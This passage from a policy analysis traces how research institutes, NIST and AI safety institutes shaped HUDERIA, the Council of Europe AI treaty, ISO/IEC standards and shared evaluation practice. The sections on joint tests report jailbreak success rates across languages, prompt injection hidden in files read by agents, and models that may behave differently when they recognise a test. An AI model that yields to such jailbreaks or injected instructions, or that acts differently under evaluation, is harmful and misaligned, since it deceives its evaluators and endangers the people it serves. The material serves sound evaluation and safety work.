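The adopted text kept the proposal's main sequence and its idea that an initial analysis of context should determine how much further work a system needs. Some of this may have come from the outline that CAHAI gave the institute. Positionality reflection is common in social research but unusual in an intergovernmental guide to managing risk, so it probably did not come from diplomats. Its inclusion suggests that the adopted text kept some of the academics' thinking as well as their headings.

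The institute had proposed an "assurance" framework, one that would also give others documented grounds for trusting a system. The adopted method still calls for users to document parts of their work, but it has no separate assurance stage. HUDERIA therefore gives outsiders less help in judging the quality of a company's assessment than the original title implied.

The largest change was that the method became less prescriptive. It went from calling consultation "essential" to saying that it "can be considered". Pak's presentation is only a summary, so small differences in wording may be Pak's own, but this difference is too large to explain that way. The adopted text also describes the five consultation steps as illustrative and leaves the final choice to the authorities or the project team.

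It is unclear who asked for the softer wording. The committee had just completed its trial with member states, and on 15 July 2024 the EU's governments authorised the European Commission to negotiate the method on the Union's behalf. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement by the Council of the Context Based Risk Analysis (COBRA) Resources* (2025) shows that the Commission needed further permission to endorse first the method and then the model. It also reports that the Commission was satisfied with how the model reflected the EU's comments. The institute had no vote, and governments evidently took even the voluntary texts seriously enough to negotiate over them.

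### Article 16 and the voluntary method

Article 16 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must take account of a system's context, the severity and probability of its effects and, where appropriate, the views of the people affected. They must apply throughout the system's life. Parties must also assess the need for a moratorium or ban on some uses.

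These are much the same elements as HUDERIA's, and the committee examined a draft of the method in January 2023, before the treaty text was settled, so the institute's work could have affected Article 16. But both texts also draw on established human rights practice. The Council of Europe describes scale, scope, probability and reversibility as "well-known variables", and its definition of severity follows the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Hoxtell credits campaign groups with securing the requirement to conduct impact assessments. Ministers had also raised the subject in 2020, so the treaty would probably have included some duty of this kind without the institute.

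The legal link between the treaty and HUDERIA is deliberately weak. HUDERIA is not mandatory and is not "intended as an interpretive aid" to the treaty. A party can meet Article 16 with NIST's AI RMF, a national procedure or a method of its own, provided it achieves what the treaty requires. Following HUDERIA does not create a presumption of compliance, unlike following a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act. The hospital in the example could complete all four parts of HUDERIA and still lose a legal claim brought by a patient.

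The treaty's explanatory report carries more weight than HUDERIA in interpreting the treaty, although it is not an authoritative interpretation. Stoyanova argues that courts can use it as a supplementary means of interpretation because the committee negotiated it together with the treaty text. An expert who wanted to affect how judges read Article 16 would therefore have had more influence through even a short addition to the explanatory report than through a long contribution to HUDERIA.

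### What states settled among themselves

The two most contentious issues, private companies and national security, provide the strongest evidence against a large role for the institute in the treaty. The first drafts, from June 2022 and early 2023, covered AI activities by both public and private actors. Stoyanova found that the July 2023 draft removed direct regulation of private actors and several specific rights for individuals, such as a right to human review of a decision.

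The United States insisted that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf. Canada, Japan and the UK supported it. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default but to let states exempt them. Under the final compromise, each party must address the risks from private companies, either by applying the treaty's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen.

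Hoxtell treats this as an exemption for most private activity and expects it to weaken the treaty. The Council of Europe's own summary, which CAIDP reproduces, presents the two options as alternative ways to comply. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private actors, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose the second, vaguer option of taking other measures, even though its HUDERIA pilot dealt only with companies' products. A Ukrainian firm can therefore volunteer to use the institute's method while its government keeps more freedom to choose which treaty principles to impose on it.

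The US and the EU more or less swapped sides on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly to stop governments with poor human rights records from joining while exempting their security services. But EU member states had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The Americans eventually gave way. Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. National defence is outside the treaty altogether.

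The American position on companies reflected the limits of the president's powers and an undecided Congress, and the Commission's position on security reflected a bargain inside the EU. Neither dispute was about how best to assess an AI system, so better evidence from a research institute would probably not have changed either position. A treaty that applied directly to companies would have given many more organisations a reason to use the method the institute had proposed.

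In January 2023, the committee also excluded non-state participants from the group that drafted the treaty text. Officials told Hoxtell that this would speed up the work and let governments speak frankly after several leaks. Campaign groups protested that they had contributed for more than two years. The 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry could still attend plenary meetings and comment on drafts, but had little time to do so.

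Organisations excluded from the drafting group could still influence the treaty. Officials acknowledged that arguments from campaign groups had changed language in the treaty and especially in the explanatory report, and a government delegation could have carried the institute's ideas into the drafting group in the same way. The negotiating record might show whether this happened, but when Stoyanova asked about it in 2025, the committee's secretariat replied that the preparatory works, including states' positions, "are not publicly accessible".

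### The extent of the institute's influence

There is good evidence that the institute influenced HUDERIA. The committee commissioned the institute's proposal and then took its advice for two years, and the adopted method kept the proposal's main structure. Without the institute, the Council of Europe could still have produced an impact assessment, since CAHAI already had an outline and Pak's presentation lists many earlier models, including guidance from the Danish Institute for Human Rights and a checklist by the European Commission's expert group. But that assessment would probably have had different steps and treated the limits of the assessors' own perspective differently.

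The public evidence supports only a small contribution by the institute to the treaty, mainly in explaining ideas that CAHAI had already chosen. The institute may have helped delegates agree on what a risk duty should contain, and closed records could contain evidence of a larger role. It did not determine which activities the treaty covers, and it could not make its own method, HUDERIA, compulsory. HUDERIA's practical importance therefore depends on whether governments and companies adopt it, as Ukraine's ministry has.

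## NIST and international technical standards

Like HUDERIA, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, but it is much better known, and American companies say it has changed policy abroad. In submissions to the White House in 2025, IBM called it "a means of influencing AI policy alignment" with allies, and PepsiCo credited it with leading partner countries to governance models that fit American principles. These statements are weak evidence of influence because they are praise given in a government consultation. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026), a keynote by the head of NIST's AI standards division, includes both.

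NIST helps to write many of the ISO and IEC standards on AI. The earliest of them probably owe little to the AI RMF, despite claims that it shaped these standards. NIST took many of the AI RMF's definitions from ISO and the OECD.

### How ISO and IEC make a standard

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, dates from 2017. It takes a standard through the stages below, usually over about three years.

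| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on | What NIST can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body proposes a project, sometimes with a draft | Two-thirds of the active members that vote approve, and at least five promise experts | Write the draft in advance |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | The group agrees that the text is ready | Supply experts, wording or the editor |
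| Committee draft | National bodies send comments | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote if consensus is in doubt | Help write the American comments |
| Draft international standard | All national bodies vote and comment over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of active members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Argue for an American yes or no |
| Final draft | National bodies vote over eight weeks | The same thresholds | Very little, since only editorial changes are possible |
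| Publication | ISO and IEC issue the standard and review it within five years | None | Propose a revision |

Most substantive debate takes place at the working and committee stages. Experts in a working group act in a personal capacity, so a NIST scientist can win a point there without an agreed American position. Later objections must come through national bodies, and the working group must respond to each comment. If the main vote leads to no technical changes, the committee can skip the final vote.

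Each project also has an editor, who maintains the draft and adds what the group agrees on. ISO's rules require editors to set aside their national point of view. But when the group has agreed only on an idea, the editor usually writes the first version of the wording.

### NIST's work in the committees

NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a March slide deck, lists 15 projects the agency contributes to, all but one of them in SC 42. The projects include a generative AI amendment to the committee's terminology standard, a series on testing AI systems, and guidance on the risks of generative AI. NIST supplies the editor for only one project, ISO/IEC 25870, a common data format for reporting AI incidents.

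The list is good evidence of NIST's access to the drafting, but it does not record what NIST proposed in each group or what the group accepted.

The agency also tries to influence which standards the committees work on first. It has ranked possible topics by urgency and scientific maturity. Terminology, testing methods and security are in the top group, while explainability is among the topics that NIST thinks still need significant foundational research. A country that accepted this ranking would put off a standard on explainability.

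In its slides, NIST also invites Americans to "help form coalitions to push back on ill-founded work". Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether such a coalition had blocked a standard, because ISO committees generally do not publish ballots or national comments.

### The four functions of the AI RMF

Congress ordered NIST to develop the AI Risk Management Framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST asked the public for information, held three workshops and consulted on a concept paper. It then released drafts in March and August 2022, according to Inside Tech Media, and the final version in January 2023.

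NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work of managing AI risks into four functions, which a company could apply when developing a program that ranks job applicants.

- Govern covers the company's policies, responsibilities and training. The company might require a named executive to approve each release.
- Under map, the team describes the program's purpose and the people it may affect, then decides whether to go ahead. It might learn that recruiters plan to reject the lower half of the list unread.
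- Measure covers testing, before release and regularly afterwards. Here the team could compare the scores of equally qualified men and women.
- In the manage function, the company ranks the risks and chooses whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each one. If women scored lower, it could retrain the program or withdraw it.

The govern function applies throughout, and teams normally start with map before moving to measure or manage. The four functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of which describe a result without prescribing how to reach it.

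The AI RMF also does not set an acceptable level of risk. Two companies could find the same gap between men's and women's scores, follow the framework faithfully and make opposite decisions about release. This flexibility makes it easy for other governments to align their guidance with the AI RMF, because they have to give up very little, but it also means that alignment may change little. NIST is now revising the framework, according to *AI RMF Core* (2023), a web version of the framework's central chapter.

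### What a crosswalk shows

A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of one document to those of another. One of the best known matches NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023 on AI management systems, which are the policies and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. Outside auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, but the AI RMF has no certificate.

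Microsoft prepared this crosswalk from the final draft of the ISO standard, and NIST hosts it. The crosswalk matches Govern 1.4, which calls for a risk management process based on "transparent policies, procedures, and other controls", to three clauses of the ISO standard.

| Clause of ISO/IEC 42001 | What the company must do | Connection with Govern 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1.2, AI risk assessment | Define a consistent way to identify, analyse and evaluate risks | Establishes the process |
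| 6.1.3, AI risk treatment | Choose responses and controls, and get management's approval for the plan | Establishes the controls |
| 8.3, AI risk treatment | Carry out the plan and check that it works | Produces the outcomes |

If the company with the job-ranking program were already certified to ISO/IEC 42001, it could reuse its risk records to meet much of Govern 1.4. It might still fall short on transparency, since the three clauses require it to keep records but not to show them to applicants. The crosswalk helps the company find where the documents overlap, but it does not establish that they are equivalent or that either borrowed from the other.

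NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* warns that listing a crosswalk does not mean that NIST endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other. NIST staff review each submission, but mistakes remain. For example, Microsoft's table gives guidance section B.2.2 the title "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another.

The same page lists crosswalks to several foreign and international frameworks.

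| Framework | Who provided the crosswalk | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI and the proposed EU AI Act | NIST | January 2023 |
| Singapore's AI Verify | NIST | October 2023 |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | Japan's AI safety institute | April 2024 (terms) and September 2024 (concepts) |
| South Korea's Guidebook for Development of Trustworthy AI | The Korean standards association TTA | December 2024 |
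| Singapore's AI Verify, compared with NIST's guidance on generative AI | Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA | May 2025 |

These lists are not reliable evidence of American influence, because the dates do not always fit. Singapore launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, in May 2022, eight months before NIST finished the AI RMF. NIST's first draft had appeared only two months earlier, so it is unlikely to have determined the design of AI Verify. Singapore had more opportunity to draw on NIST's July 2024 guidance on generative AI when it later extended its framework to that technology.

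Japan is a more plausible case. It published its guidelines in April 2024, 15 months after the AI RMF, and its safety institute hosts a Japanese translation of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2024). This supports Iyer's claim that Japan used the AI RMF as a model, but it shows only that Japanese officials took an interest in the framework. The crosswalks came out after the guidelines were complete, and a country might want one because it had written its own text and needed to explain the differences to American companies.

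Crosswalks can affect what companies do even if no foreign government changes its rules. An American firm that has organised its work around the AI RMF can use a crosswalk to answer a Singaporean customer's questions about AI Verify without redoing that work. This makes the AI RMF more useful abroad and gives companies less reason to replace it.

### Whether the AI RMF shaped the ISO standards

ISO/IEC 23894, the committee's guidance on managing AI risk, covers much the same ground as the AI RMF and came out a month later, in February 2023. But the finished AI RMF came too late to affect the standard's substance. NIST released it together with a crosswalk to the final draft of ISO/IEC 23894, and by then the committee could make only editorial changes.

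According to the crosswalk NIST now publishes, ISO/IEC 23894 follows the structure of ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, whose current edition dates from 2018. NIST also drew on ISO 31000 for the AI RMF. This shared source can explain the similarity between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894 without any influence from NIST, although NIST's 2022 drafts might have reached the committee in time.

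INCITS/AI, the committee through which Americans take part in SC 42, compared the AI RMF with two other standards, ISO/IEC 5338 on the life cycle of AI systems and ISO/IEC 5339 on AI applications. Its crosswalk, which NIST hosts, describes the framework and the standards as "developed independently with some shared foundations" in ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's 2022 standard on terminology. The committee had little reason to understate American influence, which makes this description more credible.

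NIST's AI RMF lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and two of them, safety and privacy, have no counterpart in the crosswalk's account of ISO/IEC 5339. The ISO/IEC standard includes controllability and predictability, which are not on NIST's list. Most of its discussion of trustworthiness comes from a 2020 ISO/IEC report.

No such statement covers ISO/IEC 42001, which matters more because companies can be certified to it. It appeared 11 months after the AI RMF, and American experts had a chance to bring NIST's ideas into the working group. But the clauses that match Govern 1.4 come from an older standard, ISO/IEC 27001 on information security management. Its 2013 edition already had clauses 6.1.2, 6.1.3 and 8.3, with the same headings except that they referred to "information security" instead of "AI".

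The AI RMF may have affected other parts of ISO/IEC 42001, such as the detailed guidance in its annexes. But on the public evidence, it is safer to say that the two documents are compatible than that one shaped the other.

NIST had a better opportunity to influence later standards. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, in 2025, more than two years after the AI RMF. NIST is also contributing to ISO/IEC 25568, on the risks of generative AI, and published its own list of 12 such risks in 2024. If the finished standard contained the same 12 categories, including any unusual ones, that would be much stronger evidence of NIST's influence than a crosswalk.

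NIST reports that standards explicitly refer to the AI RMF, and the ETSI standard on AI security is one example. But a standard can cite a document simply because readers may find it useful.

### Definitions that NIST took from ISO and the OECD

There is firmer evidence of influence in the other direction, because the AI RMF credits the sources of its definitions.

| Term in the AI RMF | Source that NIST credits |
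|---|---|
| AI system | Adapted from the OECD's 2019 recommendation and ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) |
| AI actors, the people and organisations involved with a system | OECD (2019) |
| Risk | Adapted from ISO 31000 (2018) |
| Risk management | ISO 31000 (2018) |
| Risk tolerance and residual risk | ISO Guide 73, a vocabulary of risk terms |
| Validation | ISO 9000 (2015), on quality management |
| Reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety | ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022), on trustworthiness |

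Most of the terms a company needs to apply the framework came from international texts, though some of its language is American. NIST adapted its account of negative risk, for instance, from a circular by the White House budget office. It took its diagram of the AI life cycle from the OECD but changed it to give testing a larger role.

NIST deliberately drew on existing standards and promised to keep aligning the AI RMF with international ones. Familiar definitions would make the framework easier to adopt for companies that already followed ISO 31000.

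Some of the ideas that NIST borrowed from the OECD and ISO may have come from Americans, since the United States helped negotiate the OECD recommendation and American experts sit on ISO committees. NIST's choice of definitions also affects which risks the AI RMF covers. Even so, the framework is not a purely American export, because it draws on these international sources.

### Zero drafts

Since March 2025, NIST has been trying to contribute to the ISO process earlier and with more text. It writes "zero drafts", which are nearly complete proposals for standards, before any standards committee starts work. NIST says people had told it that AI standards were urgent but also needed a wider range of contributors, two aims that are hard to combine.

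NIST offered four topics and chose two: public documentation of datasets and models, and the testing and evaluation of AI. For each, it publishes an outline, collects comments, and then writes and revises a full draft. People can send comments by email or speak at a listening session without joining a standards committee.

The first full draft of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) came out in July 2026. It provides forms for describing a dataset or a model. The maker of the job-ranking program might use one to explain how it trained the model, which would help an employer judge whether the program suited its applicants. The draft also discusses conflicts between the aims of documentation. For example, detailed test results can help a buyer choose a model but also help an attacker misuse it.

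NIST wrote the text so that SC 42 could easily take it over. The text follows ISO's conventions for "shall", "should", "may" and "can", and its definitions of an AI system, a model and a dataset come from ISO/IEC 22989 or planned amendments to it. The British government did less of this preparation before it sent its code to ETSI, whose committee had to replace the code's definition of AI.

The draft covers only datasets and models. It leaves out complete AI systems, including the separate filters that check a model's output, because NIST considers documentation practices for whole systems less mature. Under a standard based on this draft, the public could therefore get a detailed account of a chatbot's model without learning anything about its filters, which are an important part of its safeguards. NIST has asked reviewers whether it should widen the scope.

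After revising the draft, NIST will submit it to INCITS/AI. If that committee proposes it and SC 42 accepts it as a project, NIST will no longer maintain the text. NIST expects to contribute heavily to the ISO work but to be "just one voice among many".

Neither zero draft appears to have reached SC 42 yet. Comments on the documentation draft closed on 16 September 2026, the deadline given in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). For testing, the project's web page still listed only an outline at the end of July, although Schlenoff's slides report two released drafts. By 5 December, NIST had not announced the submission of either draft in its AI news.

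The project has not yet sped up standards. NIST took 16 months from the announcement to produce its first full draft, whereas ETSI turned the British code into a technical specification within three months of its publication. The comparison is a little unfair, because the British government had already consulted on its code and ETSI's specification needed less formal approval than an international standard. But if SC 42 accepted the documentation draft in 2027 and took the usual three years, the standard would come out in 2030. A thorough first text might shorten that process, or it might lengthen it by giving the 40 or so countries more to disagree about.

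### The AI agent standards initiative

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks, such as buying goods or managing email, with little supervision. In February 2026, the US centre and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory launched an initiative on standards for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three kinds of work: helping industry develop standards and strengthening American leadership in international bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and researching the security and identity of agents.

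If an AI agent orders a laptop, the shop needs to know whose agent it is and whether that person authorised the purchase. It also needs a reliable record in case the customer later denies placing the order. In a concept paper, NIST (2026) asked for advice on these identity questions and on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

The paper drew more than 600 emails, according to Schlenoff. Many organisations wanted NIST to build on existing protocols instead of creating new ones. Some raised the harder case of agents that pass tasks to other agents or work across several companies. NIST planned to summarise the responses, define a project and eventually publish a practice guide with example designs.

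This work had produced no international standard by mid-2026, when Schlenoff said in a keynote that "no consensus standards yet exist for agents". Schlenoff also called governance methods designed for older, predictive AI "brittle" when applied to agents. The AI RMF predates the wide use of agents, so NIST cannot simply offer it to the committees as a solution.

SC 42 may not make the main decisions about agents either. NIST acknowledges that developers sometimes create agent protocols outside the formal standards bodies. They can release these protocols without a vote by any country. If most companies had already built their products around one protocol, an ISO committee would find it hard to choose another. NIST would then have had more effect by finding a security flaw in the protocol while its developers could still fix it easily than by winning an argument in the committee several years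 later.

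## Safety institutes and shared testing methods

Testing methods, like agent protocols, can spread without a vote. AI safety institutes are trying to agree on how to test AI models. If enough evaluators adopt the same method, it can act as a rule even though no standards body has approved it.

Suppose a bank wants an outside firm to test a chatbot before the bank buys it. If every testing firm asks each question several times and reports how uncertain its scores are, a developer that offers one score from one attempt will look careless, even though no law or standard requires repeated attempts. A standards committee may later write this practice of competent evaluators into a standard, or a regulator may treat it as the mark of a sound test, and the practice then becomes hard to avoid.

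| Link in the chain | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Institutes agree how to measure | Observed: they published points of consensus in February 2026 and guidance in July |
| Evaluators and companies test in that way | Partly observed: other institutes and independent evaluators use UK AISI's testing software, which does not mean that they follow the guidance |
| A code or standard refers to the practice | Not shown: the guidance cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is a year older |
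| Regulators or courts rely on the reference | Depends on the previous link |

### The Network and its change of name

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from theirs.

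Members give different reasons for taking part. The British minister for AI described the Network's mission as making trust "the foundation of progress". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the US centre founded the Network and takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Members can still agree on measurement, because a government that fears biological weapons and one that wants reliable office software both need tests with repeatable results.

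### The joint tests

The first joint test, a pilot for the Network's launch in November 2024, used one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. British, American and Singaporean experts tested its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its abilities in several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, and later exercises focused on that problem.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which the institutes ran in the months before February 2025. That exercise had a parallel strand on cyber security. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the third exercise, which was on AI agents. Its results first came out in July 2025.

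| | Second exercise: languages | Third exercise: data leaks and fraud | Third exercise: cyber security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Singapore | Singapore | UK AISI |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | A larger closed model and a smaller open one, both unnamed | Two open models, both unnamed |
| Tasks | Up to 699 prompts per language on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking | 156 tasks per language | 119 hacking puzzles from two public benchmarks |
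| Languages | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu | Not compared |
| Scoring | One AI judge, checked by people | Two AI judges, checked by people | Whether the agent found a hidden string of text |

Neither report lists the US among the participants, although the cyber security strand used the US centre's version of one benchmark.

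The second exercise tested whether two models that refuse harmful requests in English also do so in other languages. Some prompts were direct requests for help, for example with downloading pirated software undetected. Others were jailbreaks, which are meant to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. A separate model rated each reply, and speakers of the language checked its ratings. The human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

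Singapore ran the tests in every language, while Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems. In Japan's run, jailbreak attacks against one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. The model resisted only about 36% of the Japanese attacks, whereas the worst acceptability rates for jailbreaks in the joint results were around 50%. These figures are not strictly comparable, because people scored the joint results and Japan seems to have scored its own run automatically. A regulator that required a minimum score would need to specify who does the scoring.

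The AI judge also made different mistakes in different languages. In one set of 800 Japanese replies, people found 111 unacceptable and the judge missed 59 of them, but it never rejected a reply that people had accepted. In Kiswahili, it rejected some acceptable replies and counted more replies as refusals than the Kenyan annotators did, whereas in Japanese it counted fewer than people did. Correcting for a lenient judge in one language could therefore make the results worse in another.

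Some disagreements came from annotators' judgment or national law rather than software. One prompt asked how a rogue agent had disabled copyright protection. The model gave similar answers in English and French, but only the French annotator thought the answer detailed enough to act on. Canada's team, which evaluated the Cantonese replies, found that some misuse prompts did not apply under Canadian law. A request to copy *The Waste Land*, for example, involves no infringement in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in 2016.

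**The third exercise** gave agents simulated tools, such as email and banking functions. An agent passed if it refused a harmful request, ignored malicious instructions hidden in a file, or handled a vague request safely, for instance by asking which of two people with the same name should receive a document. On average, the larger model passed about 46% of the tasks and the smaller one about 23%. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) points out that a test of an agent must examine both the result and how the agent reached it. This makes scoring harder, and the two AI judges' scores differed from people's on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

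The institutes' summaries of the same English results differ. Canada's institute gives the larger model's pass rate as 57.1%, while France's gives 60%. The report does not explain this gap of four or five tasks. The smaller model passed more often in French (35%) than in English (24%).

Canada's work on Farsi suggests why such results can mislead. When the user's own request was harmless, both models did better in Farsi than in English, even when a file contained a malicious instruction. But the agents failed more often to operate the Farsi tools, and the Canadian team concluded that the agents were less able to follow harmful instructions, not more cautious. The team expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. If a rule required only a minimum pass rate, an agent could meet it by being too incompetent to carry out harmful instructions.

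South Korea varied the larger model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, and found no significant effect on safety. In the cyber security strand, which UK AISI ran with Australia and the EU AI Office, a higher temperature made Model E less successful and hardly affected Model F. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models. Faults in the test also affected scores. In one puzzle, a wrong file name caused four of ten attempts to fail.

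The institutes influenced one another on a small scale, with members' feedback changing how the others tested. In the second exercise, annotators could see the AI judge's verdict and which model had written the reply. Japan recommended hiding both, and for the third exercise Singapore kept the AI verdicts off the main scoring sheet. The group also used two AI judges instead of one.

### The best-practice document of July 2026

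In February 2026, the Network listed eight areas of consensus and five open questions from the San Diego meeting. Members agreed, among other things, that evaluators should state their purpose, allow others to repeat their work and report uncertainty, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The agreed points are general enough that few evaluators would object to them. Members had not agreed on how flexible a reporting template should be or what evaluators should keep secret.

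The guidance that followed in July, *Best Practice* (2026) by NAAIMES (the abbreviation of the Network's new name), is more specific. It guides outside evaluators who use existing automated tests through their work in order. The example here is an evaluator who wants to know how well a model answers graduate-level chemistry questions.

The evaluator first defines the ability to be tested and looks for a suitable public benchmark. If the best models already score close to full marks, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. If its questions were in a model's training data, the score may reflect memory. The evaluator must also decide whether automatic scoring is suitable and check any AI judge against human judgements on a sample of answers.

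The next step is capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model's performance reflects what it can do. An evaluator who adjusts the prompt and reports the score on the same questions will probably overstate the model's ability. The guidance calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. As a rule of thumb, an evaluator with 200 chemistry questions might use four for early experiments, 150 for adjusting the prompt and the remaining 46 only for the final score.

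The evaluator runs a small trial before the full test, asks each question several times, and keeps complete logs that include the model version and settings. Reading the logs can reveal problems that an average score hides, such as the model looking up answers online or behaving differently because it recognised a test. The company that hosts the model may also have served a degraded version, so the evaluator should compare early results with published scores.

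The document does not explain how to build a test or interpret the results. It also excludes tests of safeguards, including refusals, and tests of agents, which were the subjects of the second and third joint exercises. It makes no recommendation about languages, although the February list included testing across languages and cultures. Some lessons from the exercises appear, such as repeating tests and checking AI judges, but these are common advice that could have come from elsewhere.

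The American and British contributions are easier to trace. The document builds "most notably" on NIST AI 800-2, the US centre's draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, and uses it for the design principles of comparability, realism and cost control. NIST had already said in February that the Network's consensus reflected this draft and other work by the centre. But the Network adopted the term "capability elicitation", which UK AISI uses in its own publications, rather than the American draft's "performance optimisation". The three-way split also comes from a UK AISI protocol. The two institutes clearly influenced the document's content and vocabulary, but it is less certain how much the advice would have differed without them, because the document also cites guides by independent research organisations such as METR and RAND.

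Individual members have since taken up some of the open questions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) covers the complete applications people use. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, asks evaluators to disclose enough for others to understand and trust their results. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada would still withhold details such as data on chemical or biological weapons. It also reports that France advises evaluators with little money to ask first which decision their work will inform. The Network plans to work on agents next.

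### Inspect

Software can spread a testing method faster than a document can, because people who adopt the software also adopt some of the testing choices built into it. UK AISI released its testing framework, Inspect, as open-source software in April 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. An evaluator supplies the questions or tasks, specifies how the model should attempt them and chooses how to score the results. Inspect then sends the tasks to the model, handles errors and records what happened. UK AISI added dozens of ready-made tests in November 2024, and in June 2026 it published an Engineering Playbook with more of its research software.

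Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, use Inspect. They think it could become the industry standard if the British government keeps supporting it, which implies that it is not the standard yet. In the cyber security tests, UK AISI supplied code to translate the models' messages and tool calls into Inspect's format. The July guidance recommends frameworks of this kind and names Inspect and Moonshot, the Singaporean software that ran the multilingual tests.

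If most evaluators used Inspect, its log format would become the usual one, and a standards committee would have a practical reason to choose a compatible format. But using Inspect does not commit evaluators to particular tests or passing scores. Two companies could both use it, choose different tasks and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Its spread is therefore good evidence that UK AISI has influenced how evaluators work, but much weaker evidence that it has influenced their judgements about risk.

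### From best practice to formal standards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) now openly hopes its methods will reach formal standards. In September 2026, the British prime minister committed the UK to working towards principles and standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable AI systems. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, explains the institute's part in this. It argues that AI has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that some risks now emerge during development, before a model's release.

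The institute writes that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements", which it has no power to do. It wants to work with companies and others to develop best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". The post is clear evidence that the institute intends to complete the chain's third link, but it is too recent to show whether standards bodies will cooperate. The work also depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

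*The Role of AI Safety Institutes* sets out a case for involving the institutes more directly. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that they suit this work because they have technical experts, international contacts and the ability to bring people together, and are also part of government. It considers three models of membership:

- the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, which ten countries and the EU endorsed at the May 2024 summit;
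- the United States and the other signatories, together with China;
- a globally inclusive group.

The three types of group could operate side by side, with the institutes keeping the results consistent. A group of signatories could probably agree fastest. Adding China would bring in the other main country that develops advanced AI models. A global group would have the best claim to speak for the people the standards affect, but would find it harder to agree. The Network does not include China and is closest to the group of signatories, with Kenya added.

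*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a University of Oxford paper, draws on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards. The interviewees praised the standards bodies' reputation, procedures and broad international representation, but thought the bodies struggled with questions of values and with fast, complex technical change. The paper concludes that standards bodies should concentrate on well-established "trailing-edge" issues and develop partner organisations to handle "leading-edge" technical ones. A safety institute could be one of those partners. A related Oxford comparison, *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, found that existing standards are often abstract, were not designed for the most advanced models and do not keep pace with them. It recommends combining the standards' systematic approach with the newer methods in companies' own safety frameworks.

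The joint tests show how quickly a leading-edge method can go out of date. In the cyber security strand, doubling an agent's budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models. By early 2026, UK AISI had found that evaluators needed large budgets to see what recent models could do in such tasks. If a standard had fixed the budget at 2.5 million tokens in 2025, evaluators who followed it would soon have underestimated the danger. Under its usual three-year procedure, ISO might not have published that standard yet.

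### The case for formal procedure

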